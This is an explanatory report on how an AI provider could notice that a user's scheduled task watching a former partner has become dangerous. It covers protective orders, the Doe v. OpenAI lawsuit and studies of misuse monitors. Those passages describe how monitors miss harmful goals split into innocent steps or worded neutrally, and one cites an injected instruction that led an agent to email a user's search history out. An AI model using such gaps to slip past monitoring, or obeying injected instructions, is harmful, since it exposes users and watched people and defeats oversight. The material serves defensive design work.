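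Separation and stalking also appear in research on killings. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Associated with Intimate Partner Femicide*, a systematic review, includes a study of 208 women in the United States whose partners killed or tried to kill them between 1994 and 1998. That study identified stalking, earlier violence and separation as factors. Two Spanish studies in the same review, of 168 and 162 violent men, also list separation. *PROTOCOL*, the plan for another review of risk factors for the killing of women, names estrangement and threats to kill, and includes stalking among further risks.

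In the Italian cases covered by *Femicide Fatal Risk Factors*, the most frequent motive was the killer's inability to accept the end of the relationship (23.3%), followed by jealousy between the partners (15.6%). Current partners committed 44% of the killings and former partners 16%, so danger can begin before a relationship has formally ended. Only a quarter of the women had already suffered violence from their killer, so a record without violence is weak evidence of safety.

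These studies mostly start with a killing and look back. Killings are rare, and many people look at a former partner's profile after a break-up without ever becoming violent. The research supports a provider making a new decision after a separation, but the provider cannot use it to determine whether Sam is dangerous.

Separation may also be hard to interpret, because former partners can stay friends or raise children together, and some couples reunite. Blocking is a clearer signal, because Dana has taken a specific step to limit contact with Sam. Dana might move to get away from Sam or to start a new job, and the provider can't tell which from the move alone.

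#### The law

A protective order is a court order that forbids a named person from contacting, approaching or harassing another. When a court issues one against Sam, the task's text stays the same, but the court has contradicted the facts on which the task was approved. Whether reading public posts breaches the order depends on its terms and on local law. The provider can decide to stop supplying the reports without settling that question.

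The provider also needs to know whom the order protects. If the order protects the user, it may support their claim to need a warning. A check that recorded only that an order exists between the two people could treat a victim as a stalker.

A court may also change an order after issuing it, either to forbid more or to allow limited contact, for example about children. The end of an order does not show that Dana now welcomes the attention, so it should not by itself restart the task.

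#### The user

Sam can also change while everything else stays the same. Someone who began by missing a former partner may become fixated on them or start making threats. The man in Harrison Dupré's report talked to ChatGPT about his fiancée for months before he harassed her online. Few of those conversations would have been available for a check on the first day.

Research identifies some warning signs, but an assistant would have trouble using them. In the police study, a recorded history of psychological distress or drug use predicted moderate violence by stalkers but not severe violence. A history of alcohol use without drugs did not predict moderate violence. *Understanding Verbal Violence Perpetration Among Intimate Partner Stalkers* links verbal violence to distress, drug use and physical violence in the same incident reports. It suggests that police and victims who know these links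 might prevent escalation to physical violence, but does not show that this works.

*Factors Associated with Revictimization in Intimate Partner Violence* (Bellot, Muñoz-Rivas and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies of women who suffered partner violence again. Childhood abuse was the strongest risk factor, and others included alcohol and drug use, recent physical violence and the severity of the violence. Sam's one-sentence instruction contains none of this information, most of which belongs to a person's history or a police file.

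Some of it might appear in Sam's other conversations with the assistant. But a provider that suspended tasks whenever a user seemed distressed would interfere with many people who are no danger to anyone, at a time when they may be looking for help. A threat against Dana is different, because it shows hostility towards the person the task watches.

#### The task

Escalation is an increase in how often, how closely or by how many means one person watches another. When it happens through edits to the task, the provider has direct evidence of it. Sam might add another site, ask for the names of people in Dana's photos, or change a daily run to an hourly one, which multiplies the checks on Dana by 24.

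A task can escalate gradually through edits that each look minor next to the previous version. A provider would notice this more easily if it compared each new version with the one it originally approved. It would also need to consider the user's tasks together, since a second task about Dana increases the monitoring without changing the first.

It is less certain how well escalation predicts violence. The surveys and case records above mostly count stalking and violence after both have happened. To find out whether closer watching comes before violence, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. The Italian study attributes 14.4% of the killings to an escalation of violence that began with quarrels, but that is an increase in violence, not in watching. For now, the better reason for a provider to act on escalation is that closer watching is more intrusive for Dana whether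 or not violence follows.

#### The findings

Sam's instruction asks for "anything new", so what the task reports depends on what happens in Dana's life. On most days that may be a photograph or a comment about a film. One day it may be the street where Dana has just moved, perhaps because a friend mentioned it in a public comment on Dana's page. The instruction, schedule and sources haven't changed, but Sam now knows where to find Dana.

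An acceptable task can become unacceptable even if the provider knows everything about the user's intentions. A fan might ask for news about a singer and receive the singer's home address. The task and the fan's relationship with the singer have not changed, but the next report could do more harm. If Dana has moved to get away from Sam, a single report is enough to cause harm.

#### Several changes at once

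One event, such as a separation, can set off several others. Dana may block Sam, move and apply for a protective order, while Sam grows angrier and wants to know more. Each of these changes could matter to the provider, but the stored task doesn't record what Dana has done for protection. Dana's steps may even make Dana's public profiles more valuable to Sam, who has lost other ways of hearing about Dana.

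Changes can also make a task more acceptable. Dana might reconcile with Sam, or stand for election and become a proper subject for a journalist's daily check. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the authority that a task needs can fall as well as rise. A provider that reconsidered tasks only after bad news would leave some refusals in place too long, although that mistake would usually harm Dana less than an outdated approval.

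A provider can see edits to a task more easily than other changes, but Sam may never make one. If the reports keep arriving, Sam has no reason to change the instruction, so it could stay the same through the break-up, the block, the court order and the move.

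## How could a provider learn that a protective order has been issued?

A protective order should be one of the easiest changes to verify among those that leave Sam's instruction the same. It has a date, a text and two names, and a judge has signed it. But the court sends it to Dana, Sam and the police, and nobody sends it to the company whose assistant reads Dana's profiles every morning.

### From an emergency order to a final one

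In California, a police officer can telephone an on-call judge at any hour to ask for an emergency protective order, so the first order can come within hours. It expires at the end of the fifth court day or on the seventh calendar day, whichever comes first, which gives the protected person time to apply for a longer order. Sam's task could run every morning while the emergency order is in force and continue after it expires.

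The next stage is a temporary restraining order. Dana applies in writing, and the court normally decides on the same day or the next business day, often after hearing only Dana's side. The order lasts until a hearing, which the court usually has to hold within 21 days. Before then, somebody has to serve Sam, the respondent, by handing over the papers in person. If nobody can find Sam, the court can postpone the hearing and extend the temporary order.

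At the hearing, Sam can answer the allegations. The judge may refuse to make a further order or make one for up to five years. Either side can later ask the court to change or end that order, and Dana can ask for it to be renewed without proving new abuse.

In England and Wales, a family court can likewise make a non-molestation order under the Family Law Act 1996 without first telling the respondent, if the case is urgent. It then holds a hearing at which the respondent can object. Breaching the order is a crime only if the respondent knew about it.

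A provider that recorded only that an order existed would therefore soon be out of date. It would need to know the order's current stage, when it expires, what it forbids and whether Sam has been served. If the provider stopped the task before Sam was served, the stop might be Sam's first clue that Dana had gone to court, so what the provider tells the user matters too.

### Does reading public posts breach an order?

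A typical order forbids contact, threats, harassment and coming within a set distance of the protected person. Silently reading a public page is not obviously any of these.

California's Family Code goes further. Unless there is good cause not to, a court must forbid the respondent from taking any action to obtain the protected person's address or location. Sam's request for "anything new" doesn't mention an address, but if a report included one, Sam would have trouble explaining why the task was still running.

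The Code also lets a court forbid "disturbing the peace" of the protected person, which means destroying that person's mental or emotional calm. This includes coercive control, such as monitoring someone's movements, communications or daily behaviour, and it can be done through online accounts and other technology. A daily report on Dana's posts looks a lot like that kind of monitoring, but if Dana didn't know about it, a court would still have to decide whether it had disturbed Dana's calm.

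It is less clear whether a protective order in England and Wales forbids monitoring. The Family Law Act does not define molestation, and orders commonly forbid the respondent to harass or pester the other person. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists monitoring a person's internet use as an example of behaviour associated with stalking, but that does not settle what an order under the Family Law Act forbids.

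In both places, a judge can remove much of the doubt by writing a term about online monitoring into the order. A provider that has the text can look for such a term, but one that knows only that an order exists can't tell whether the court has addressed online monitoring.

### Four ways the information could arrive

The table compares four channels. Its entries are judgements based on how each channel works, because nobody appears to have measured them for AI assistants.

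| Channel | Likely delay | Reliability | Room for false reports | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and police databases | A day or so where courts send records promptly | High for the record itself, lower for matching it to an account | Small | High: the provider would screen users against police records |
| The user's messages or connected email | Often short once the user has the papers, but the information may never arrive | Good if the order itself appears, weak for a passing remark | Moderate | High if the provider goes looking |
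| A report from the watched person | Depends on when that person discovers or suspects the task | Good with a copy of the order | Considerable without one | Moderate: the reporter hands over sensitive papers |
| A court order addressed to the provider | Days after someone applies, but the application may come months late | Very high | Very small | High for both people if the papers become public |

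#### Court and police databases

The FBI keeps a national file of protective orders in the National Crime Information Center, a database that American police use daily. Police, other criminal justice agencies, and courts that hear domestic violence or stalking cases can query the file. It is also used for background checks on gun buyers. A company that runs an AI assistant has no access to it.

Even the police won't find every order in the national file, because states choose whether to send their orders to it. A record also needs an identifying number, such as the respondent's date of birth, which the applicant may not know. State registers can be more complete. California, for example, requires courts and police to send an order to its register within one business day.

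When an officer finds a match, FBI policy is to ask the agency that entered the record to confirm that the record is still valid and concerns the right person. An AI provider would find this harder because it may know Sam only by a first name and an email address.

A provider could not rely on web searches to learn of a protective order. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2265(d)(3), bars states, tribes and territories from publishing information online about an order, or an application for one, if this is likely to reveal the protected person's identity or location. Governments may still share the information through secure official registers to enforce the orders.

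This rule protects Dana from anyone who might use a court website to find out where Dana lives. It applies only to what governments put online, so it does not stop Dana from giving the provider a copy of the order, and a paper file at the courthouse may still be open to visitors.

A legislature could let providers query an official register for a yes-or-no answer on whether a protective order exists between two named people. But the provider would have to identify both people and send their names to the government for every task about a private individual, even though most users would have no order against them.

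A less intrusive option would let Dana choose, by ticking a box on the application form, whether the court sends the order to certain companies. Dana might not know which assistant Sam uses, so the court would need to offer a standard list, and every company on it would learn about the order.

#### The user's own messages and email

Sam may be the first person to tell the provider. Someone who has just received court papers might well paste them into a chatbot and ask what they mean. If Sam has connected an email account, the assistant may find a lawyer's letter about the order when it summarises the inbox.

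An order that a user shares with the assistant can be excellent evidence, because it names both people and sets out the terms. The assistant still has to read it carefully, because the user might be the person the order protects, a paralegal working on someone else's case or a novelist. A user who writes that an ex "tried to get a restraining order" may be describing an application that the judge refused.

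The provider could search for such evidence or act only on what the assistant comes across in its ordinary work. Searching would mean reading users' legal correspondence, including confidential advice from their lawyers, and would find nothing when a user keeps that correspondence elsewhere. Acting on a document the user has just shown the assistant is much less intrusive. But a conversation about the order will not affect Sam's task unless the provider connects the two.

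The provider's response should also be narrow. A respondent who asks what an order forbids may be trying to obey it, and many would stop asking if they could lose their whole account for it. The provider can end the task about Dana and still help Sam understand the order.

#### A report from the watched person

Dana has the strongest reason to tell the provider about the order and can send a copy. But Dana has to know or suspect that Sam uses an assistant to watch Dana. The owner of a public profile usually can't see that someone's assistant has read it. Dana may suspect something only when Sam mentions a detail that Sam should not have known, and would still have to guess which company to contact.

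The provider can check much of a report against its own records. If Dana gives Sam's name and email address, the provider can look for a task about Dana on Sam's account. If it finds one, it knows that Sam is having Dana watched. It still has to confirm that the person who sent the report is Dana.

Someone who truthfully reports being watched may not be the person who needs protection. A victim might use a task to watch for a violent former partner, who could then truthfully complain that she is watching him without his consent. A city councillor could make the same complaint about a journalist. A copy of the protective order helps because it shows which of the two people the court protected, and the provider could ask the court to confirm that the copy is genuine.

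The provider's reply to a report also should not reveal whether a task exists, because an abuser could otherwise use the reporting form to discover what precautions a victim had taken. The provider can still acknowledge the report and act on it.

The papers may contain Dana's address, the names of Dana's children or an account of violence. The provider needs only the parties' names, the dates, the relevant terms and a way to verify the order, so it could let Dana black out the rest.

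### Laws that make companies act on a survivor's request

Most companies can decide how to handle a report from a victim, but in a few industries American legislators have set deadlines and listed the proof a company may ask for. The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 covers shared phone contracts, and California's SB 1394, from 2024, covers cars with remote services. California's SB 50, a bill from the 2025–26 session, takes a similar approach to connected devices such as cameras and locks.

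| | Safe Connections Act | SB 1394 | SB 50 (bill text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the survivor can request | Separation of the survivor's line, or the abuser's, from a shared phone contract | An end to another person's remote access to the car | An end to the abuser's access to a connected device |
| Proof of abuse | A statement from a listed professional, or an official record such as a police report or protective order | None if the driver proves legal possession of the car | Documents similar to those for phone lines |
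| Proof of a connection to the product | The line is on the shared contract | Legal possession, or a domestic violence restraining order that covers the car | Legal possession or control of the device |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two days |

The Safe Connections Act does not require a conviction or a protective order. A doctor, a social worker or someone at a victim support organisation can provide the signed statement, so a survivor who has never gone to the police can still make a request. The phone company must keep the documents confidential and securely dispose of them within 90 days. It has more time if it cannot technically separate the line by the deadline.

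SB 1394 requires even less of the driver, who must show a right to the car but does not have to describe what happened in the relationship. The manufacturer cannot require the account holder's approval, which matters because the account holder may be the abuser.

None of these laws would help Dana. They let survivors end someone else's access to a phone contract, car or device that the survivors use, and survivors must prove their own connection to it. Dana has no account with Sam's provider and owns nothing that the task depends on. A similar law for AI assistants would have to give rights to the person a task is about.

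Such a law could borrow the list of documents and the rule on disposing of them, but the deadline of two business days would be less suitable. If Dana made a request on a Friday afternoon, the provider would have until Tuesday, and Sam could receive four more morning reports. A provider could suspend the task while it checked the documents, but then a false request would also suspend the task immediately. This matters most when the user is a victim who relies on the task for warning.

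### Doe v. OpenAI

A court order addressed to the provider is the most authoritative of the four channels. *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, shows how many other events can come before such an order. A woman using the name Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. The case involved an automated flag, a report from Doe, an arrest and two kinds of court order, though it did not involve a scheduled task.

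The account of events before the lawsuit comes mainly from the *Complaint* (2026) by Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC. No court had tested its allegations when it was filed. Doe had not seen the man's conversations with ChatGPT and relied on the reports he sent her, his own descriptions, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her.

| Date | What allegedly happened | How OpenAI could have known |
|---|---|---|
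| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI deactivates the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day | Its own automated system flagged the account |
| 29 August 2025 | OpenAI restores the account and apologises | This was its own decision |
| Around the end of August 2025 | The man emails OpenAI a link to a ChatGPT report that names Doe | Its Trust and Safety team received the email |
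| 13 November 2025 | Doe reports him as her stalker and asks for a permanent ban | She emailed both Trust and Safety and customer support |
| 15 November 2025 to 6 January 2026 | He leaves threatening messages and sends a death threat that he had encoded with ChatGPT | Only the encoding took place on its service |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony charges | The complaint describes no notice to OpenAI at the time |
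| Undated | Doe obtains an emergency protective order | The complaint's account of the facts does not mention anyone sending it to OpenAI |

#### The flag and the reinstatement

The automated flag was for weapons, not stalking, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flag was correct could have cleared the account without considering any danger to Doe. Her lawyers allege that a member of OpenAI's safety team reviewed the account and called the deactivation a mistake, although the account contained conversations that named people the user was targeting.

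They also point to a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe's evidence for that title is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, about four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so it does not show that the conversation existed when the reviewer looked. Elsewhere, the complaint cites the title as a sign that he became more dangerous after the reinstatement.

Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", may have been less sinister than it sounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, a legal blog post, says it probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen, but describes this as guesswork. A provider that scanned only titles could easily mistake something harmless for a threat or miss a real threat.

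#### The victim's notice

Doe's report was about as specific as a provider could expect from someone outside the service. She gave the man's name and email address, described the reports he was making and how he was using them, and offered further documents. The passages Edelson PC quotes from her report do not mention a protective order.

Customer support replied the next day that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. Doe says she heard nothing more. If her account is right, OpenAI delayed even though it had been told who the user was and what the victim wanted.

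OpenAI had allegedly missed an earlier warning too. The man had emailed the link to his report about Doe in a complaint about losing his paid subscription. The Trust and Safety team responded to the complaint by telling him to check that he had logged in correctly. A warning can be missed like this when the person handling the message is trying to solve a different problem.

The earliest date OpenAI gives for its later suspension of the account is 8 April, 146 days after Doe's notice on 13 November. A daily task like Sam's would have run about 146 times in that period.

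#### The protective order and the arrest

The case provides little evidence about how OpenAI handles protective orders, because it is unclear whether the company knew about Doe's. In California, an emergency order lasts at most a week, so hers could have expired long before she sued.

The arrest did not keep the man away from ChatGPT for long either. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the state took too long to transfer him there, and on 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release. The dismissal had nothing to do with whether he was dangerous, so a provider would have made a serious mistake by treating it as proof that the danger had passed.

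#### The order against OpenAI

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI on the day of the release decision and sued the next day. They asked the court to make OpenAI block the man's access, ensure that he had not opened new accounts and tell Doe if he tried to get back in. They also wanted OpenAI to warn the police and other potential victims of any threat, and to hand over his chat logs. The order they sought against OpenAI was separate from Doe's protective order against the man.

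Judge Harold Kahn granted part of Doe's application on 13 April. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This channel worked within days of the application, but it required a lawsuit, and Doe already knew which company to sue because the man had copied her on his emails to OpenAI.

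OpenAI said that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, but Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI offered to suspend it on 9 April, after they had told the company about their application. OpenAI's statement that it was first informed on 8 April is also hard to reconcile with the November report, if it received that report and replied as Doe alleges.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement. The company said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards support. In the quoted statement, OpenAI did not say what happened to Doe's report.

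Doe may also struggle to prove that OpenAI caused her injuries. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, calls the causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*. Even if Doe lost on that question of legal liability, her November report could still have given OpenAI good reason to look at the account.

#### The free-speech objection

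The man was not a party to the lawsuit, and the court suspended his access without hearing from him. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this raises serious problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The post accepts that an emergency order might be justifiable, especially after another court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell, but doubts whether a judge can restrict someone's communications in a separate case where they have no chance to respond.

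According to the blog's research assistant, who attended the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that an order blocking the man from ChatGPT for every purpose would be too broad, because he might also use it to find information. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law barring registered sex offenders from social media.

The objection applies to court orders. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, there is no First Amendment problem if OpenAI itself chooses to cut off a user. The argument about breadth would also be weaker against an order to stop a single task, such as Sam's daily report on Dana, because Sam could still use the assistant for everything else. But Sam would have a fair claim to be heard, particularly if the order lasted for years.

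The court was due to consider a longer injunction against OpenAI on 6 May. No press report of that hearing has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the suspension continued or whether the man had a chance to respond.

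## What does a check at every run or every alert add?

News of a protective order helps Dana only if the provider compares it with Sam's task before the task runs again. A check at each run is one way to do that. It can also detect some changes that nobody reports, if they show up in the task or in what the assistant reads.

### How a run check works

For Sam's task, a run check could work like this:

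1. The system loads the stored instruction, the schedule, the list of tools and any answers Sam gave at set-up.
2. It gathers current context, such as edits to the task, the results of earlier runs, and any court order or report from Dana that the provider has received.
3. A classifier or a language model compares all this with the provider's rules and produces a verdict or a risk score.
4. If the score is below a set threshold, the assistant visits Dana's profiles. Otherwise, the system holds the run.

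The provider could instead run the check after the assistant has read the pages but before it does anything with them. Checking before the visit is better for Dana, because a run stopped at that point collects nothing, but checking afterwards gives the provider more evidence. For example, if Sam's account could open Dana's profile yesterday but can't today, Dana may have blocked Sam or deleted the profile.

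### Why the same words usually get the same verdict

If the second step turns up nothing new, the check assesses the same sentence as the day before, with the same rules and probably the same model.

If a check caught 20% of harmful tasks worded like Sam's, ten independent attempts with the same chance of success would catch about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the verdict depends only on the wording, ten checks would still catch only 20%, because a task that passes once will pass every time.

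Language models fall somewhere in between, since they can answer the same question differently at different times. A provider can make use of that variation at set-up by asking the model several times, without waiting ten mornings. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors, which are systems that read an AI agent's work and flag misuse, and for most of its models it averages five scores for each message. Repeating a check that varies at random also gives harmless tasks more chances to fail.

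The verdict on a task can change even though its wording hasn't, when the provider has tightened its rules or replaced the model. Either change is a good reason to recheck every stored task once, but not at every run.

Sam's wording, "anything new", is also the kind that models tend to pass, because it contains no alarming words on the first day or the hundredth. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that many models react more to alarming vocabulary than to the danger itself. When the researchers replaced hazard words with neutral ones, models with publicly available weights largely lost their ability to step in before harm occurred, while the leading closed models lost less of it.

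A check at each run therefore adds little unless it has new information. That information can come from outside the task, for example from a court order, or from the runs themselves.

### One run or the whole history

A check can assess each run separately, using the instruction and whatever the assistant has read that morning. A cumulative check also considers the earlier runs. The table shows ten invented runs of Sam's task, starting on a Tuesday.

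| Run | What is new on Dana's profiles | What it adds to the earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tuesday) | A photo from a named café, taken before work on Monday | A place Dana goes |
| 2 (Wednesday) | A group photo from Tuesday's running club | Another place |
| 3 (Thursday) | A joke about Wednesday's late train home | How Dana travels |
| 4 (Friday) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 (Saturday) | A colleague's comment welcoming Dana to a named firm | Dana's new workplace |
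| 6 (Sunday) | A comment about a film | Nothing of note |
| 7 (Monday) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8 (Tuesday) | Another photo from the café | Dana may go there every Monday |
| 9 (Wednesday) | Another photo from the running club | Dana may go there every Tuesday |
| 10 (Thursday) | Another joke about the train | Dana may take it every Wednesday |

Most of these runs would pass if checked one at a time. Run 5 might fail because it shows Sam where to find Dana on a working day. The others mention only a café, a running club, a film and some jokes about trains. But by run 10, Sam knows where Dana works and where Dana is likely to be at certain times on three days of the week.

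A cumulative check couldn't have found this routine in the first week, because nothing had repeated yet. When the first repetition comes in run 8, the system could hold the report or leave out the café's name, but Sam would still have the five reports from the week before.

OpenAI's monitoring tasks can already use information from previous runs, and a cumulative check would need access to the same record.

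### What experiments show about history

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied a similar problem in office work. An agent might read a customer file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak data. The researchers had an AI agent attempt 40 tasks repeatedly in a simulated workplace, which produced 357 records of its work. They tested several monitors on 72 of these records, 38 of which ended in a violation and 34 of which were safe.

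One monitor was a language model that judged each step with no memory of the previous ones. A second version also received the three most recent actions. The researchers' own monitor kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. It used this record to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

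Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on 582 conversations in which someone splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, typically about seven, and on 583 harmless conversations. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations, then counted how many harmful ones it caught.

| Experiment | What the monitor had | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
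|---|---|---|---|
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | The current step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | The current step and three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | A running record of risk | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Pramod and colleagues | The assistant's current message | 78.4% | At most 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues | The whole conversation so far | 95.6% | At most 10% |

The large gap in the office experiment may have little to do with history. The researchers' monitor was also given each task's category, and violations were concentrated in two categories. All 100 records of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every record in those two categories would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flagging 11.7% of the safe records.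 The monitor also classified most steps by the same rules that the researchers used to define a violation, while the language model had to make its own judgement.

The comparison by Pramod and colleagues is fairer because it tested the same model with and without the earlier messages. The model missed 21.6% of harmful conversations without those messages and 4.4% with them. Even without history, it may have caught as many as it did because the assistant in many of these conversations took a plainly harmful step well before the final one. Sam's ten runs include no such step, so a check on single runs would probably do worse there.

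A longer record doesn't always make a check more accurate. In the office experiment, giving the language model three recent actions raised its false alarms by nine percentage points and its detections by only five. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents (2025)* found that computer-using agents were much harder to monitor than ordinary chatbots, even when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning or used summaries of its work.

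#### When the monitor steps in

Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. For each harmful conversation, they marked a window from the assistant's first harmful commitment to the action that completed the goal. The monitor with the full conversation raised its first flag inside this window in 16.6% of cases, compared with 33.4% for the monitor without history. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

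Sun and colleagues found the same tendency. They gave 16 models 1,139 records of agents heading towards a hazard, such as deleting protected files. The models saw each record one step at a time, with the full history. The best model, GPT-4o, stepped in at the right time and for the right reason in 40.74% of cases. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of cases and too late in 0.4%. Stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the exact figures may be out of date.

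For Sam's task, stopping early would mean holding a report because the café photo might later become part of a pattern. That would protect Dana, but the same caution would also stop a football fan's or a journalist's task. Stopping late is also harder to define here than in these experiments, because each report makes Dana's routine clearer and no single action completes the harm.

#### What the monitor judges

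It also matters what the provider asks the monitor to judge. Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on prompt injection. A monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation did barely better than chance. A monitor that was given the same history but judged the assistant's latest action separated harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well as the intent monitor on the split-up requests. This suggests asking the monitor whether this morning's report would tell Sam where to find Dana, rather than whether Sam's request sounds harmful.

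Even monitors of this kind often flagged an assistant that had behaved well. For all but a few models, they flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. If Sam's assistant left the firm's name out of its report in run 5, a monitor might still stop the task because the firm had appeared on the page.

None of these experiments followed a scheduled task over weeks. The office records had at most 25 steps, and an AI model wrote the assistant's side of every conversation that Pramod and colleagues tested. The experiments support giving the check at each run some history, but we can't tell from them how many tasks like Sam's it would catch.

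A similar method has at least worked on real traffic. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse of an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. A model summarised each interaction, and then a model summarised each user's summaries together to look for patterns. This can reveal a click farm, for example, where each click looks like someone testing a website but thousands of them defraud advertisers. Apart from deliberate tests, the worst misuse Anthropic had found this way was a limited amount of advertising spam.

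### What an alert check adds

At set-up, the provider could only guess that Sam's task might reveal a new workplace. By the alert check on run 5, the assistant has drafted a message that names the firm. The system could hold the message, or remove the firm's name and send the rest.

Eight of the ten runs above produce an alert, but if Dana posted only twice a month, Sam's task would need about 24 alert checks a year.

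An alert check, like a run check, can use a single finding or the whole history. The second café photo looks as harmless as the first unless the check has access to the earlier alert.

#### ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI has used a check of this general kind in ChatGPT Pulse. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced the feature, which researched topics overnight for Pro subscribers and delivered short summaries in the morning. It chose topics based on their chats, their feedback and connected apps such as their calendar. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, every topic passed through "layered safety checks" before the user saw it.

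OpenAI therefore had a way to check each day what an unattended assistant had found before delivering it. Its stated aim was to avoid showing harmful content that broke its policies. That aim may or may not have covered an ordinary post about someone's new job. OpenAI didn't say what the checks looked for or how often they blocked something.

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew Pulse and directed its users to scheduled tasks, for which its help page describes no equivalent check.

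OpenAI also checks what ChatGPT finds on the web. *Transparency and content moderation* says that ChatGPT search may not link to or show certain websites, including those with "exposed personal data". That could keep a leaked list of addresses out of Sam's report, but it probably wouldn't exclude a colleague's friendly comment on Dana's own page.

#### Where an alert check comes too late

By the time of an alert check, the assistant has already read Dana's pages and may have saved the results. Holding the message keeps the firm's name from Sam only if Sam can't find it elsewhere in the product, for example by asking the assistant what the last run found. The provider therefore also has to remove the finding from the stored results.

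That creates a problem, because the task uses those results to recognise what is new. If the colleague's comment disappears from them, the next run will find it again and draft the same alert. The system could keep a reference number for the comment, without its contents, so that later runs skip the comment.

Sam can also learn something from a missing alert. If Sam usually gets a report after a busy day on Dana's profiles but one morning gets none, Sam may guess that the system is holding something back. The profiles are public, so Sam can check them. A weekly digest would make the omission harder to notice, because the assistant could leave out one item among several.

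An agent may also act without alerting anyone. Sam might ask it to save each finding in a document, or to reply whenever Dana posts. Checking only alerts would miss both, so the check would have to cover everything a run sends, saves or changes.

It must also finish before any of those things happen. *Agent Safety From Within (2026)* gives the example of an agent that reads a note containing a hidden instruction and emails a week of its user's search history to an outsider. The safety model LlamaGuard3-8B flagged a risk while the agent was retrieving the history, but its risk score had fallen back to 0.15 by the step that sent the email. A verdict on the whole job would have come after the email was sent. Similarly, a provider that reviewed Sam's alerts at the end of each week might spot the pattern, but Sam would already have read them.

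### When the run and the alert coincide

In an event-triggered task, the event that starts a run is often the very thing the user wants to know.

Suppose Sam's hiking club emails its members whenever someone joins a walk, with that person's name in the subject line. Sam asks ChatGPT for an alert whenever Dana's name appears. Gmail tasks can filter messages by subject, so each run starts with a message about Dana, and almost every run leads to an alert. Checking both the run and the alert would mostly repeat the same work.

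A single check at the start of the run could use the email that triggered it. The provider would then see the actual finding, which is the main advantage of an alert check, before the assistant had looked anything up. The check would be too late to keep the email out of Sam's inbox, but it could stop the assistant from drawing attention to the email or adding it to a record of Dana's walks.

The overlap is smaller when the trigger is broad. A Slack task can respond to every new message in a channel, and if only a few concern Dana, most runs will end without an alert. OpenAI may also group several events, so one run can contain several findings and the check has to assess them all.

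### The privacy cost of checking again

The more history a check uses, the more the provider has to keep and read. By run 10, the best evidence against Sam's task is a list of where Dana goes and when, which is the kind of file the check is meant to prevent. The provider, a company Dana may never have dealt with, would hold that list, and an employee, a hacker or someone with a court order might obtain it.

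Sam loses privacy too, especially if the check also draws on Sam's emails and conversations. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that false alarms can expose harmless conversations to human review. Most people whose tasks a provider rechecked would have done nothing wrong.

This objection applies less to using the task's own results, because the product already keeps some of them and a check can read those without making another copy. The provider could therefore let the check at every run read the task's history but not Sam's inbox.

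#### Keeping records for a short time

The provider could limit the damage by deleting each run's results quickly. OpenAI deleted Pulse's summaries after a day unless the user saved or responded to them. But the two café photos in Sam's reports are a week apart. If the provider deleted everything after five days, the check would never have both at once and would miss the habit.

OpenAI has also tried keeping only the parts of a user's history that matter for safety. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model writes them in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify.

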